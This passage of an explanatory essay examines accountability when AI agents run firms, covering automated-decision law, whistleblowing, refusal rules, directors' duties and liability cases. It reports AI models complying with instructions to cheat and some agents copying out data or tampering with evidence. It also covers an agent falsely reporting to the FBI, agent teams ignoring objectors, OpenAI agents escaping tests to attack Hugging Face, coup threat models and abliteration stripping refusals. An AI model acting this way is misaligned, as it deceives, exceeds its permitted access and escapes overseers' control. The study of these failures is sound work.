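Newsom had also pointed to rules from the state's privacy agency. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using automated systems for important decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the part on those decisions. The rules cover hiring, pay, allocation of work and dismissal when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment. For human involvement to count, a person must know how to interpret the software's output, examine it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Workers can generally opt out of such decisions unless the business lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The rules apply only to businesses with large revenues or large amounts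 of personal data, so a shop the size of Andon Market could easily be exempt.

### Whether people use these rights

Few people contest an automated decision alone. Bovens and Zouridis found that appeals against Dutch speeding fines were rare, although many drivers presumably knew they had been speeding. In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed how European courts and regulators had applied the GDPR to automated decisions, drawing on only about 70 cases. Workers also can't challenge a system they don't know about. UNI Europa, a federation of service workers' unions, warns in *Algorithmic management*, an account of its survey, that workers know too little about how these tools work.

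The successful cases have mostly had an organisation behind them. A union and a nonprofit supported the Uber and Ola drivers. In 2020 a French human rights group complained to the French privacy regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, and the case passed to the Dutch regulator. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber just under €825 million for automated deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says that the Dutch regulator found no human intervention when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings.

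Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The incidents occurred between 2018 and 2022, so some drivers had waited eight years for the decision. The fine does not compensate them, and a Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action for damages.

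The right to obtain data may be most useful to groups like these. A Dutch foundation, WIE International, has sued Uber over how it sets pay and allocates rides in seven countries. The foundation used drivers' requests for their own data to build a dataset that no individual could have assembled. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, cites a preliminary estimate by the economics consultancy Oxera that 48% of the Dutch drivers in the data had come to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These are the claimant's figures, and no court has tested them.

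A successful case may change only one result and leave the rule in place, as the tribunal's Robodebt decisions did. A firm whose AI manager dismisses workers unfairly could likewise keep its system unchanged by quickly reinstating anyone who complains. To prevent this, a regulator or court would need to see the successful complaints together and have the power to make the firm correct its system for the workers who never complained.

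## What is lost when no employee can refuse or report

Complaints usually reach a court or regulator after the harm, sometimes years after. People inside an organisation can act earlier, because a large undertaking needs many people to cooperate and any of them can decline. A clerk can refuse an order, delay it, leak it to a journalist or describe it later under oath. This check doesn't appear on organisation charts, and it often fails. Staff objected to Robodebt and the scheme went ahead, but their written objections later helped the Royal Commission establish who had ignored a warning.

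An AI-run organisation needs the cooperation of far fewer people. How much that matters depends on how often employees refused orders or reported wrongdoing, and on whether AI agents would do so in their place.

### How often employees expose fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had first exposed it, and it was often not the person who became famous for it. They credit Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower.

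Setting aside cases that came out through the company's own management or board, employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Outside auditors exposed only 10.5%.

Employees did well at exposing fraud because they could come across it in their ordinary work, while short sellers had to look for it. Money also helped, since under the False Claims Act someone who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries.

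The 17% figure probably understates what employees contribute. Staff may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists. The study also can't count frauds that employees stopped early, or frauds that managers never attempted because too many people would have had to help.

Later estimates are broadly similar. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024 that tips had uncovered 43% of the 1,921 cases in its survey, and that just over half of the tips came from employees. Employees' tips therefore uncovered about 22% of the cases. But most of the cases were thefts from the employer, which the boss usually wants to hear about.

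### Most people go along

In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected. They based the estimate on the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen, which forced all its clients to find new auditors and so face fresh scrutiny. If the estimate is right, many employees knew something and kept quiet.

Employees had good reason to fear reporting fraud. In the 2010 study, 45% of the employees who exposed a fraud did not identify themselves. Of those who gave their names, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way.

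People also comply when they have much less to lose. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange had an experimenter ask 149 Dutch students to write a message recruiting their friends for a study of sensory deprivation. He told the students that earlier participants had panicked. They could refuse, and a form in the room let them report him to an ethics committee. About 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported him. When the researchers described the situation to other students, fewer than 4% thought they would comply.

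Employees' ability to report wrongdoing can be an effective check even if most of them never use it, as long as the wrongdoing requires enough people. Suppose everyone who knows about a fraud has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 78% for 50 people and 6% for two. Real employees influence each other, so the figure for 50 people would be lower. But a firm that replaces 48 of them with AI agents still removes most of the risk of exposure, unless the agents might report the fraud too.

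### Asking a person to cheat and asking a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to test whether people ask for more cheating when a machine will do it, and whether the machine refuses.

In the first experiment, 597 participants each saw ten rolls of a die on a screen. They earned one cent for every point they reported, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four ways of reporting.

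| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Machine following rules | Stated what the machine should report for each number | About 75% |
| Machine learning from examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

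A second experiment let 801 participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that a dial lets them profit from a lie without having to state it explicitly.

The 15% comes from a strict count, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as partly dishonest. Still, owners are likely to manage an AI-run firm by setting goals, as Andon Labs did with Luna. An owner who tells an agent to make a profit doesn't have to ask for anything improper, and may never learn that the agent did something improper.

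To compare machines with people, the researchers had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own description, and those for machines did so no more often than those for people. Another 975 participants acted as the human agents and had a financial incentive to follow the instructions. When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of them refused. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.3 79%.

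A tax experiment gave similar results. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that a 35% tax would go to the Red Cross. This time they asked machines to cheat slightly more, with instructions to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human agents. The models carried out about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents fully carried out about 25% to 40% of the most dishonest instructions.

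The researchers then tested three warnings, placing each either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong, the second said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting outright. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever warning it received. In the die task, the three newer models mostly kept cheating except when the prohibition came at the end of the request. That warning would be the hardest for a developer to supply, because the developer would have to foresee each form of cheating and add a ban to every user's message.

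These models are old, and newer ones may refuse more. The human agents were strangers working for small payments, with no manager who could dismiss them, so real employees would probably refuse less often than these agents did. A further experiment suggests that competition could make the problem worse. Participants who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they chose a fully dishonest machine more readily than a fully dishonest person.

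### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions need their work. A government that loses the cooperation of its taxpayers, officials and soldiers soon has no money and nobody to carry out its orders. As AI takes over the work, governments and companies can neglect people's interests, and this could happen without any AI seeking power. Losing influence in one area then weakens people's influence in others. For example, people who no longer earn wages have less money to spend on politics, and a government that no longer depends on taxing those wages has less reason to protect their incomes.

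Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a deliberate version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone seizing power has always needed other people's help, and those people could refuse. In August 1991, for instance, hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

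1. **Loyal workforces.** A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
2. **Secret loyalties.** Somebody at an AI developer could train models to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone, and those models could then spread through the government and army.
3. **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into computers.

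*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Kulveit paper, accepts that states may lose their incentive to look after citizens but doubts that everyone would lose power. People would still own the companies and the capital, and governments could tax any money AI systems earned. The leaders of the dominant states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen to them, and there are few enough of these leaders to agree on how to stop it. The notes therefore treat gradual disempowerment mainly as a route to two more familiar dangers: AI that doesn't do what people want, and power in the hands of a few. They put the chance that everyone loses power even though AI is technically under control at about ten times lower than the chance of either danger.

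The notes also argue that society could use AI to help deal with a gradual problem as it emerged, and that handing decisions to a competent, well-motivated AI might be good for people.

This objection helps the people at the top. Once the government no longer needs a citizen's cooperation, that citizen is in much the same position whether a dozen people are still in charge or nobody is. The objection also assumes that those who notice the problem could still respond.

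Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that people would respond much sooner than they do in scenarios where humans gradually lose influence to AI. In those scenarios, each loss of influence leads to the next, and society meets catastrophe with almost no opposition. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. History contains far more conflict than that, and people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run on a sound bank. People who fear losing their place to AI could therefore start large political movements before AI is able to take it.

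Resistance is plausible, and it would matter most while people still have work to withhold. Dockers can stop a port by striking, but only until the port has replaced them. The timing of any resistance may therefore matter as much as its size.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI agents take over the work of clerks and soldiers, developers could build them to refuse some orders, as clerks and soldiers sometimes did. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues make the legal case for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They warn of "AI henchmen", agents that loyally serve their principals and break the law whenever it helps. Suing or prosecuting the principal afterwards may not be enough, particularly in government, where officials often have immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and that developers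 design the agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the principal orders otherwise. They consider this most urgent for agents that exercise government power.

The proposal has advantages over relying on employees. A law-following agent has no mortgage to pay and doesn't fear dismissal, so if it works at all, it might refuse far more consistently than the Dutch students did. It would also follow rules that a legislature made in public, rather than an employee's private and possibly eccentric conscience.

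But many of the worst orders in large organisations were lawful, or appeared lawful. The KLM cargo workers who shredded the squirrels were following a ministry's instruction. During the Dutch benefits scandal, an AI agent that followed the law as the courts then read it would have kept ruining families. An agent working on Robodebt would have had reason to refuse only if somebody had shown it the 2014 legal advice. Employees can refuse an order simply because it is cruel, but an agent that is told only to follow the law would have no reason to do so.

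Other legal questions have no clear answer when the agent has to act. For example, a company's lawyer often can't say for certain whether a discount breaks competition law. An agent would be useless if it refused whenever the law was in doubt, but if it went ahead whenever there was an argument for its principal, it would sometimes help the principal break the law.

### What the developers tell their models

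Developers already give their models rules about refusing and reporting. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, barred models from taking illegal actions and from making themselves enforcers of law or morality, such as by whistleblowing. The October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

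Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is close to Davidson and colleagues' argument. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution also bars businesses from using Claude to take clearly illegal action against their own customers.

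Anthropic is more cautious about reporting. It accepts that a good professional who had tried everything else might report severe misconduct to an outside body, and that Claude might in principle do the same. But for now it wants Claude to rule out unauthorised reporting, because Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

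Both companies, then, would let a model refuse but not go to the police. Refusal alone is a much weaker check on wrongdoing in an AI-run firm than in a human one. A company that dismisses a bookkeeper for refusing to falsify accounts has to find another bookkeeper, and the first one can testify about what happened. If an AI agent refuses, the company can change the agent's instructions or try another supplier's model the same afternoon, and the only record of the refusal may be a log that the company controls.

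### Agents that report without being asked

In tests, some models report misconduct without being told to. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* put agents into staged cases of misconduct and found that how often they reported it to outsiders varied widely between model families. Agents reported less often when their task was more complex, and more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally.

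*Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a test in which an agent working on a funding email comes across a legal document about surveillance. Kimi K2.5 reported the surveillance in 65% of runs. It never reported anything when the researchers replaced the document with a harmless one, so the surveillance had prompted the reports. DeepSeek v3.2 made no reports in the test. An employer that switched between these two models would change whether its staff included a potential whistleblower, probably without knowing it.

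*Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* tested freely available models in 128 scenarios where documents suggested that an organisation had done wrong. The models overrode their instructions up to 47.7% of the time. Some reported the wrongdoing, but others copied data out of the organisation or tampered with the evidence, so conscience is not always a good description of what these models do. Tampering with evidence makes an inquiry harder, even when an agent does it because it disapproves of its employer.

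These rates are weak evidence of how often agents would report in ordinary use. *What can be learned from scary demos* examined one such demonstration and found its instructions very unnatural. They told the agent that nobody would monitor its outputs, "so please behave", and gave it unrestricted internet access. The document the agent read sometimes said that the company suspected it of helping a whistleblower and planned to shut it down. Removing that detail changed the behaviour of one Claude model but not of another.

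### False reports

An AI agent that reads everything in a company will see many innocent things that look suspicious. Suppose it reads a million documents a year, of which 100 are evidence of serious misconduct. It recognises 90 of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the innocent documents. It will make about 1,000 false accusations, so only about 8% of its reports will be correct. A human bookkeeper reads far fewer documents and can informally ask a colleague why a payment looks odd.

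An early case shows how badly an agent can misread its situation. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine business. A Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent wrongly decided the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging its $2 daily fee, the agent tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Current models are much better, but a competitor could plant a forged document to provoke one into making an accusation.

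False reports harm the people they accuse and waste the time of the people who read them. A regulator who receives a thousand mistaken reports from one company's agents, along with 90 correct ones, will soon stop reading any of them.

*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that companies developing AI give their AI systems designated reporting channels and train the systems to use them. As AI takes over these companies' research, employees may no longer know enough about the work to notice a stolen design or a breach of the company's safety rules. An AI-run shop could similarly have its agents report to a named person whom the manager can't dismiss. That person could discard most of the false alarms by asking a few questions. But as with internal channels generally, the owner who pays for the channel may be the one committing the fraud.

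### Who decides what the AI refuses

Employees differ in what they will refuse to do, and nobody can change all their minds at once. With AI agents, a few people at the developer can decide what the agents will refuse to do in every company that uses the model. If they decide well, agents in ten thousand firms will refuse to falsify accounts, but if they miss something, or train the model to trust one person too much, possibly none of those agents will object. The same danger of identical errors arises on a much smaller scale when a clerk, a checker and an auditor are all copies of one model.

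Companies and governments would also want to influence whether AI agents refuse or report. A business can add its own instructions to a model, and if the model is freely available, it can alter the model itself. A technique called abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse, and *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* found that it also reduced reporting to outsiders. A firm planning a fraud could therefore use agents that are less likely to refuse or report it. A government could require agents to follow the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues want, but that government would also write the law and might be giving the agents their orders.

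Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers publish the rules their models follow and let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. Publishing the rules makes bad ones easier to criticise, though it doesn't prove that the models follow them.

### When one agent objects and the others carry on

An agent that would refuse an order when working alone may make no difference in a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of agents in company roles on the same twelve tasks. Ten were for a consultancy whose clients wanted, for example, to sell more painkillers or make a bank's lending more profitable. The researchers based these on real cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In the other two, a software team had to build a news recommender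 that attracted as many views as possible and a system that minimised costs when deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly by Claude's own constitution. On a scale of 1 to 7, single agents' plans for growing a social media business scored 6.53 for ethics, and the teams' plans scored 3.41. Single agents refused more often, but that accounted for only about 22% of the overall gap. An AI model did most of the scoring, but people who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

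Some agents in the consultancy raised concerns. The others ignored their emails, then stopped writing to them and passed the work among themselves. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mostly from agents that had not objected. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, rarely considered ethics at all. In the software team, one agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program but approved the proposal without comment.

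Companies sometimes sideline awkward employees too, but those employees can still go to a journalist, whereas the agents in the experiment could write only to each other.

With a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethical gap between teams and single agents almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. It stayed the same size in the news task, although both the team and the single agent behaved better than before. Among OpenAI's models, Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1, whose single agents already scored poorly on ethics, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. So the problem is not inevitable, but testing an agent alone doesn't show how it will behave in a team.

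Adding reviewers was not enough to make up for the loss of employees who could refuse or report. The consultancy's agents could object only by email, which the others were free to ignore. The software team's reviewers could reject a colleague's work, but they tended to approve it without checking whether it conflicted with their own. A firm that wanted an agent's refusal to have an effect would have to let the objection stop the work until a person outside the team had looked at it. It would also have to test whether its agents ever object.

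## Directors' duties, liability and punishment when AI runs the firm

An agent's objection is useful only if it reaches somebody with authority over the agents, and in a company the highest authority is the board of directors. If the directors miss or ignore the objection, anyone the company harms can still sue. They would have to persuade the court to treat the agents' conduct as the company's, and then find assets from which to collect damages.

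### Why directors have to be people

Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be "a natural person", meaning a human being, so neither an AI agent nor another company can sit on the board. The statute doesn't include a reason, but much of the law about directors would make little sense without this rule. Directors owe their duties personally and must use their own judgment, so they can't send a substitute to vote for them. A director from another state who accepts a seat agrees that Delaware courts may hear claims about how they use it. A judge can then question the director under oath and take away a dishonest profit.

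Britain is less strict and requires only one of a company's directors to be human. In 2014 two American law professors, Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, proposed letting companies hire other companies as their boards. A court could question the hired company's employees and seize its assets, but an AI agent ordinarily has neither employees nor assets. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, notes that the law generally lets only human officials, or collective bodies such as the board, act as a company's organs.

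The natural-person rule requires directors to be human, but a human director could still read an AI summary of the board papers, ask an AI how to vote and vote that way. Whether this would be lawful depends on the directors' duties to monitor the company and to inform themselves.

### What the board has to watch for

The duty to monitor takes its name from Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In 1996 a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for finding out whether the company is obeying the law. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they "utterly" fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or consciously fail to monitor the one they have. The directors in that case won. Their bank had paid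 $50 million over its failure to report suspicious transactions, but it had a compliance programme that reported to the board.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty somewhat stricter. Three people had died after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with listeria. The company made little besides ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical", yet the board had no food safety committee, did not discuss the subject regularly and did not require managers to report problems. Managers had received inspectors' warnings but had not passed them on to the board. The court let the shareholders' lawsuit go ahead.

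At an AI-run firm, what the agents do is at least as critical as food safety was at Blue Bell. A board with no way of knowing what they do would probably fail the first part of the test, but a monthly report would probably be enough to pass it, even if the agents wrote the report. Suppose the agents at a meal-delivery firm log 400 complaints about undercooked chicken, but their report to the board describes supplier quality as "within the normal range". The directors have a reporting system, and they have not consciously ignored a warning, because they never saw one.

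A court might decide that such a system was no system at all, and Petrin suggests one way it could reach that conclusion. Delaware law forbids directors to ignore red flags that a careful observer would see, and Petrin argues that successful lawsuits over similar harm elsewhere should put a board on notice. For example, after a jury found that Meta and YouTube had deliberately designed addictive platforms, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what the two companies' boards would do with that fact. By the same reasoning, directors who have read about the Hugging Face attack can't easily claim they had no reason to expect agents to exceed their instructions. A cautious board would want some information that doesn't pass through the agents, such as bank statements and a sample of customers' complaints.

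### How far directors may rely on AI

Directors can't check everything themselves, so Delaware law protects them when they rely in good faith on the company's records, on its officers and employees, and on experts chosen with reasonable care. Petrin finds that these protections don't cover reliance on AI tools. A director who follows an AI's advice may not know what data it used, whether the answer is accurate or which alternatives it considered. If a court decides that the director was not reasonably informed, the director also loses the usual protection for honest business decisions.

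Directors are allowed to rely on officers, so an officer could solve this by checking the AI's analysis and presenting it as their own. But an AI-run firm may have no officer who understands the business well enough to do that honestly.

Petrin adapts three conditions from the rules on human experts. Directors must use the AI's output in good faith, select the tool with reasonable care, and make sure it is competent to answer the question. They must also compare the answer with what else they know. Refusing to use AI could become a breach of duty once its use is commonplace and plainly improves results. Petrin cites another scholar's suggestion that this will happen first in risk management and compliance.

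In 2026 the Federal Court of Australia made what may be the first judicial comments on directors' own use of AI, in a case about the former managers and directors of the casino company Star Entertainment. The court saw nothing wrong with using AI to navigate long board papers. It added that a summary is no substitute for reading them carefully, and that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". Directors also can't excuse themselves by saying there was too much to read. These remarks didn't decide the case and don't bind an American court, but a Delaware judge would probably find them sensible.

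This standard is harder to meet in an AI-run firm. A director with 40 pages of papers can read them all and use the AI as a second opinion. But if agents make 2,000 decisions a day, the director has to rely on summaries and can exercise judgment only about the agents' goals, limits and supervision. Petrin expects the law to move in that direction, so that in the long run managers would answer for the systems and controls they put in place and much less for particular decisions, while liability for harm would rest mainly on the company. This fits what a director could realistically do, but it means that most of the pressure to behave well would have to come from the company's liability.

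### Where the company's liability strains

Suppose a restaurant chain's ordering agent tells a customer with a nut allergy that a dish is safe, and the customer ends up in hospital. The customer can sue for negligence by showing that the chain failed to test the agent properly, gave it an outdated ingredients list or ignored earlier mistakes. They don't need to show what went on inside the agent. Petrin argues that most harm from AI can similarly be traced to a company's failure in design, training, testing, warning or supervision, and that existing law covers such failures.

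Petrin identifies two gaps, which he thinks are narrow. One is unforeseeable harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care. The other is any offence that requires intent or knowledge that no person had. To prove fraud, for example, the allergic customer would have to show that somebody at the chain knew the statement was false.

The first gap may well be narrow, but the second is wider than it looks because many corporate crimes, including fraud, bribery, insider trading and hacking, require intent or knowledge. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that American hacking laws are badly suited to AI agents. The main federal statute requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. According to the evidence METR assembled, agents at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face without being told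 to.

Legislators could fill this gap without deciding what an AI intends, for example by adopting Ayres and Balkin's presumption about foreseeable results. On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make the companies behind AI agents liable when the agents break into other people's systems.

Petrin prefers to ask whether the company as a whole met an objective standard of care. He rejects making AI a legal person, partly because it could shield the humans behind it, and he doubts that strict liability (liability without fault) suits every use of AI, since the risks vary so much. In *Corporate Accountability for AI*, a summary of his work on the subject, he says the remaining gaps are suited to targeted reform. An objective standard of care lets a victim recover damages for carelessness, but a prosecutor must still prove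 intent to convict for fraud.

### The defence that the AI did it

Air Canada tried a bold version of this defence when it suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot had told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline then refused the discount because another page of its website said that the discount did not apply to completed trips. The tribunal called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held that the company was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

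Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, so the decision doesn't make companies liable for every false statement by an AI. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and Walters could not show that OpenAI had been careless. Petrin points out that both decisions attributed the output to the company and then assessed the company's conduct.

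*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the liability of a company that supplies hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected each time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday said that it was not his employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California held that it could still legally be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it their traditional function of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue.

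Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated, but the case already matters for AI-run firms because it gives an injured person a second defendant to sue, often a richer one. Petrin notes that in the 2024 ruling the court objected only to the allegedly discriminatory results, not to leaving hiring decisions to an algorithm. He also warns that the ruling rests on the wording of discrimination law and may not apply outside it.

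California has since barred Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law creates no new liability, and the restaurant chain could still argue that the dish didn't cause the reaction, that nobody could have foreseen the mistake or that the customer was partly to blame. AB 316 therefore leaves Petrin's first gap open.

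Federal officials have taken much the same view without a new law. Zweifel-Keegan quotes remarks about AI agents that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, made at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" He thought that describing agents as if they were people was a way for companies to avoid liability. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) summarises his position as a warning that businesses can't abdicate responsibility when an agent goes wrong.

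Ferguson's position has limits. Koenig (2026) reports that he told Congress in April that the FTC would use its existing powers but should not become an "all-purpose AI regulator". As a commissioner in 2024, he had opposed penalising Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, for what its users might do with it. So he would clearly hold a firm responsible for an agent it sends out, but perhaps not the developer of a general-purpose model. The tool comparison also works best when the agent does what it was told, so it fits less well in OpenAI's case, where the company had told its agents to take a test.

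On 30 September a senior official confirmed an industry-wide FTC investigation of AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan says the investigation also covers METR.

### California's case against OpenAI

In August 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody could yet say who was liable. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave the state's answer by suing OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later, but no executive. Florida's June suit against OpenAI, over harm to consumers, did name the chief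 executive, Sam Altman.

California doesn't accuse OpenAI of hacking, so it has no need to prove that anyone intended the attack. It relies on its law against unfair competition and on public nuisance, a claim usually directed at conditions that endanger the community. The complaint concentrates on decisions made by people:

- OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous, without the safeguards it builds into its public products, in an environment from which they could escape.
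- It missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight.
- It admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little beyond published material and redacted messages.

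OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is a few weeks old, and the state has not yet proved any of its allegations.

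California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices in question. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If misleading each of a million customers is a separate violation, each would owe $2.5 billion. The court orders may matter more than the money, because a judge could keep supervising how the company tests its models.

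Four days earlier, four campaign groups had drawn up a broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, such as an agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. As the title indicates, the groups want court orders, not damages.

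Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, observes that the agents belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue. OpenAI also has money, while a small firm running the same agents might have had too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

### Europe's revised rules on defective products

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have helped people who sue over careless use of AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, could have presumed that the carelessness caused the harm. Governments and the European Parliament made little progress on the proposal, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

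The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A rule like this would have helped Seema Misra challenge Horizon.

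But the directive would do little about most of what an AI manager can do wrong. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A worker an AI unfairly dismisses, or a supplier it cheats, can't claim under it because their loss is financial. The directive also mainly makes the AI's manufacturer liable, and a firm that uses an AI to run its business usually isn't the manufacturer.

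### What a fine has to exceed

Suppose a company can make a gain, *G*, by breaking the law. It faces a fine, *F*, and the authorities detect and prove the offence with probability *p*. Let *A* be the assets a court could actually collect when the fine falls due. If the owners care only about money, the fine deters them when

*p* × min(*F*, *A*) > *G*

where min(*F*, *A*) is whichever is smaller, the fine or the assets.

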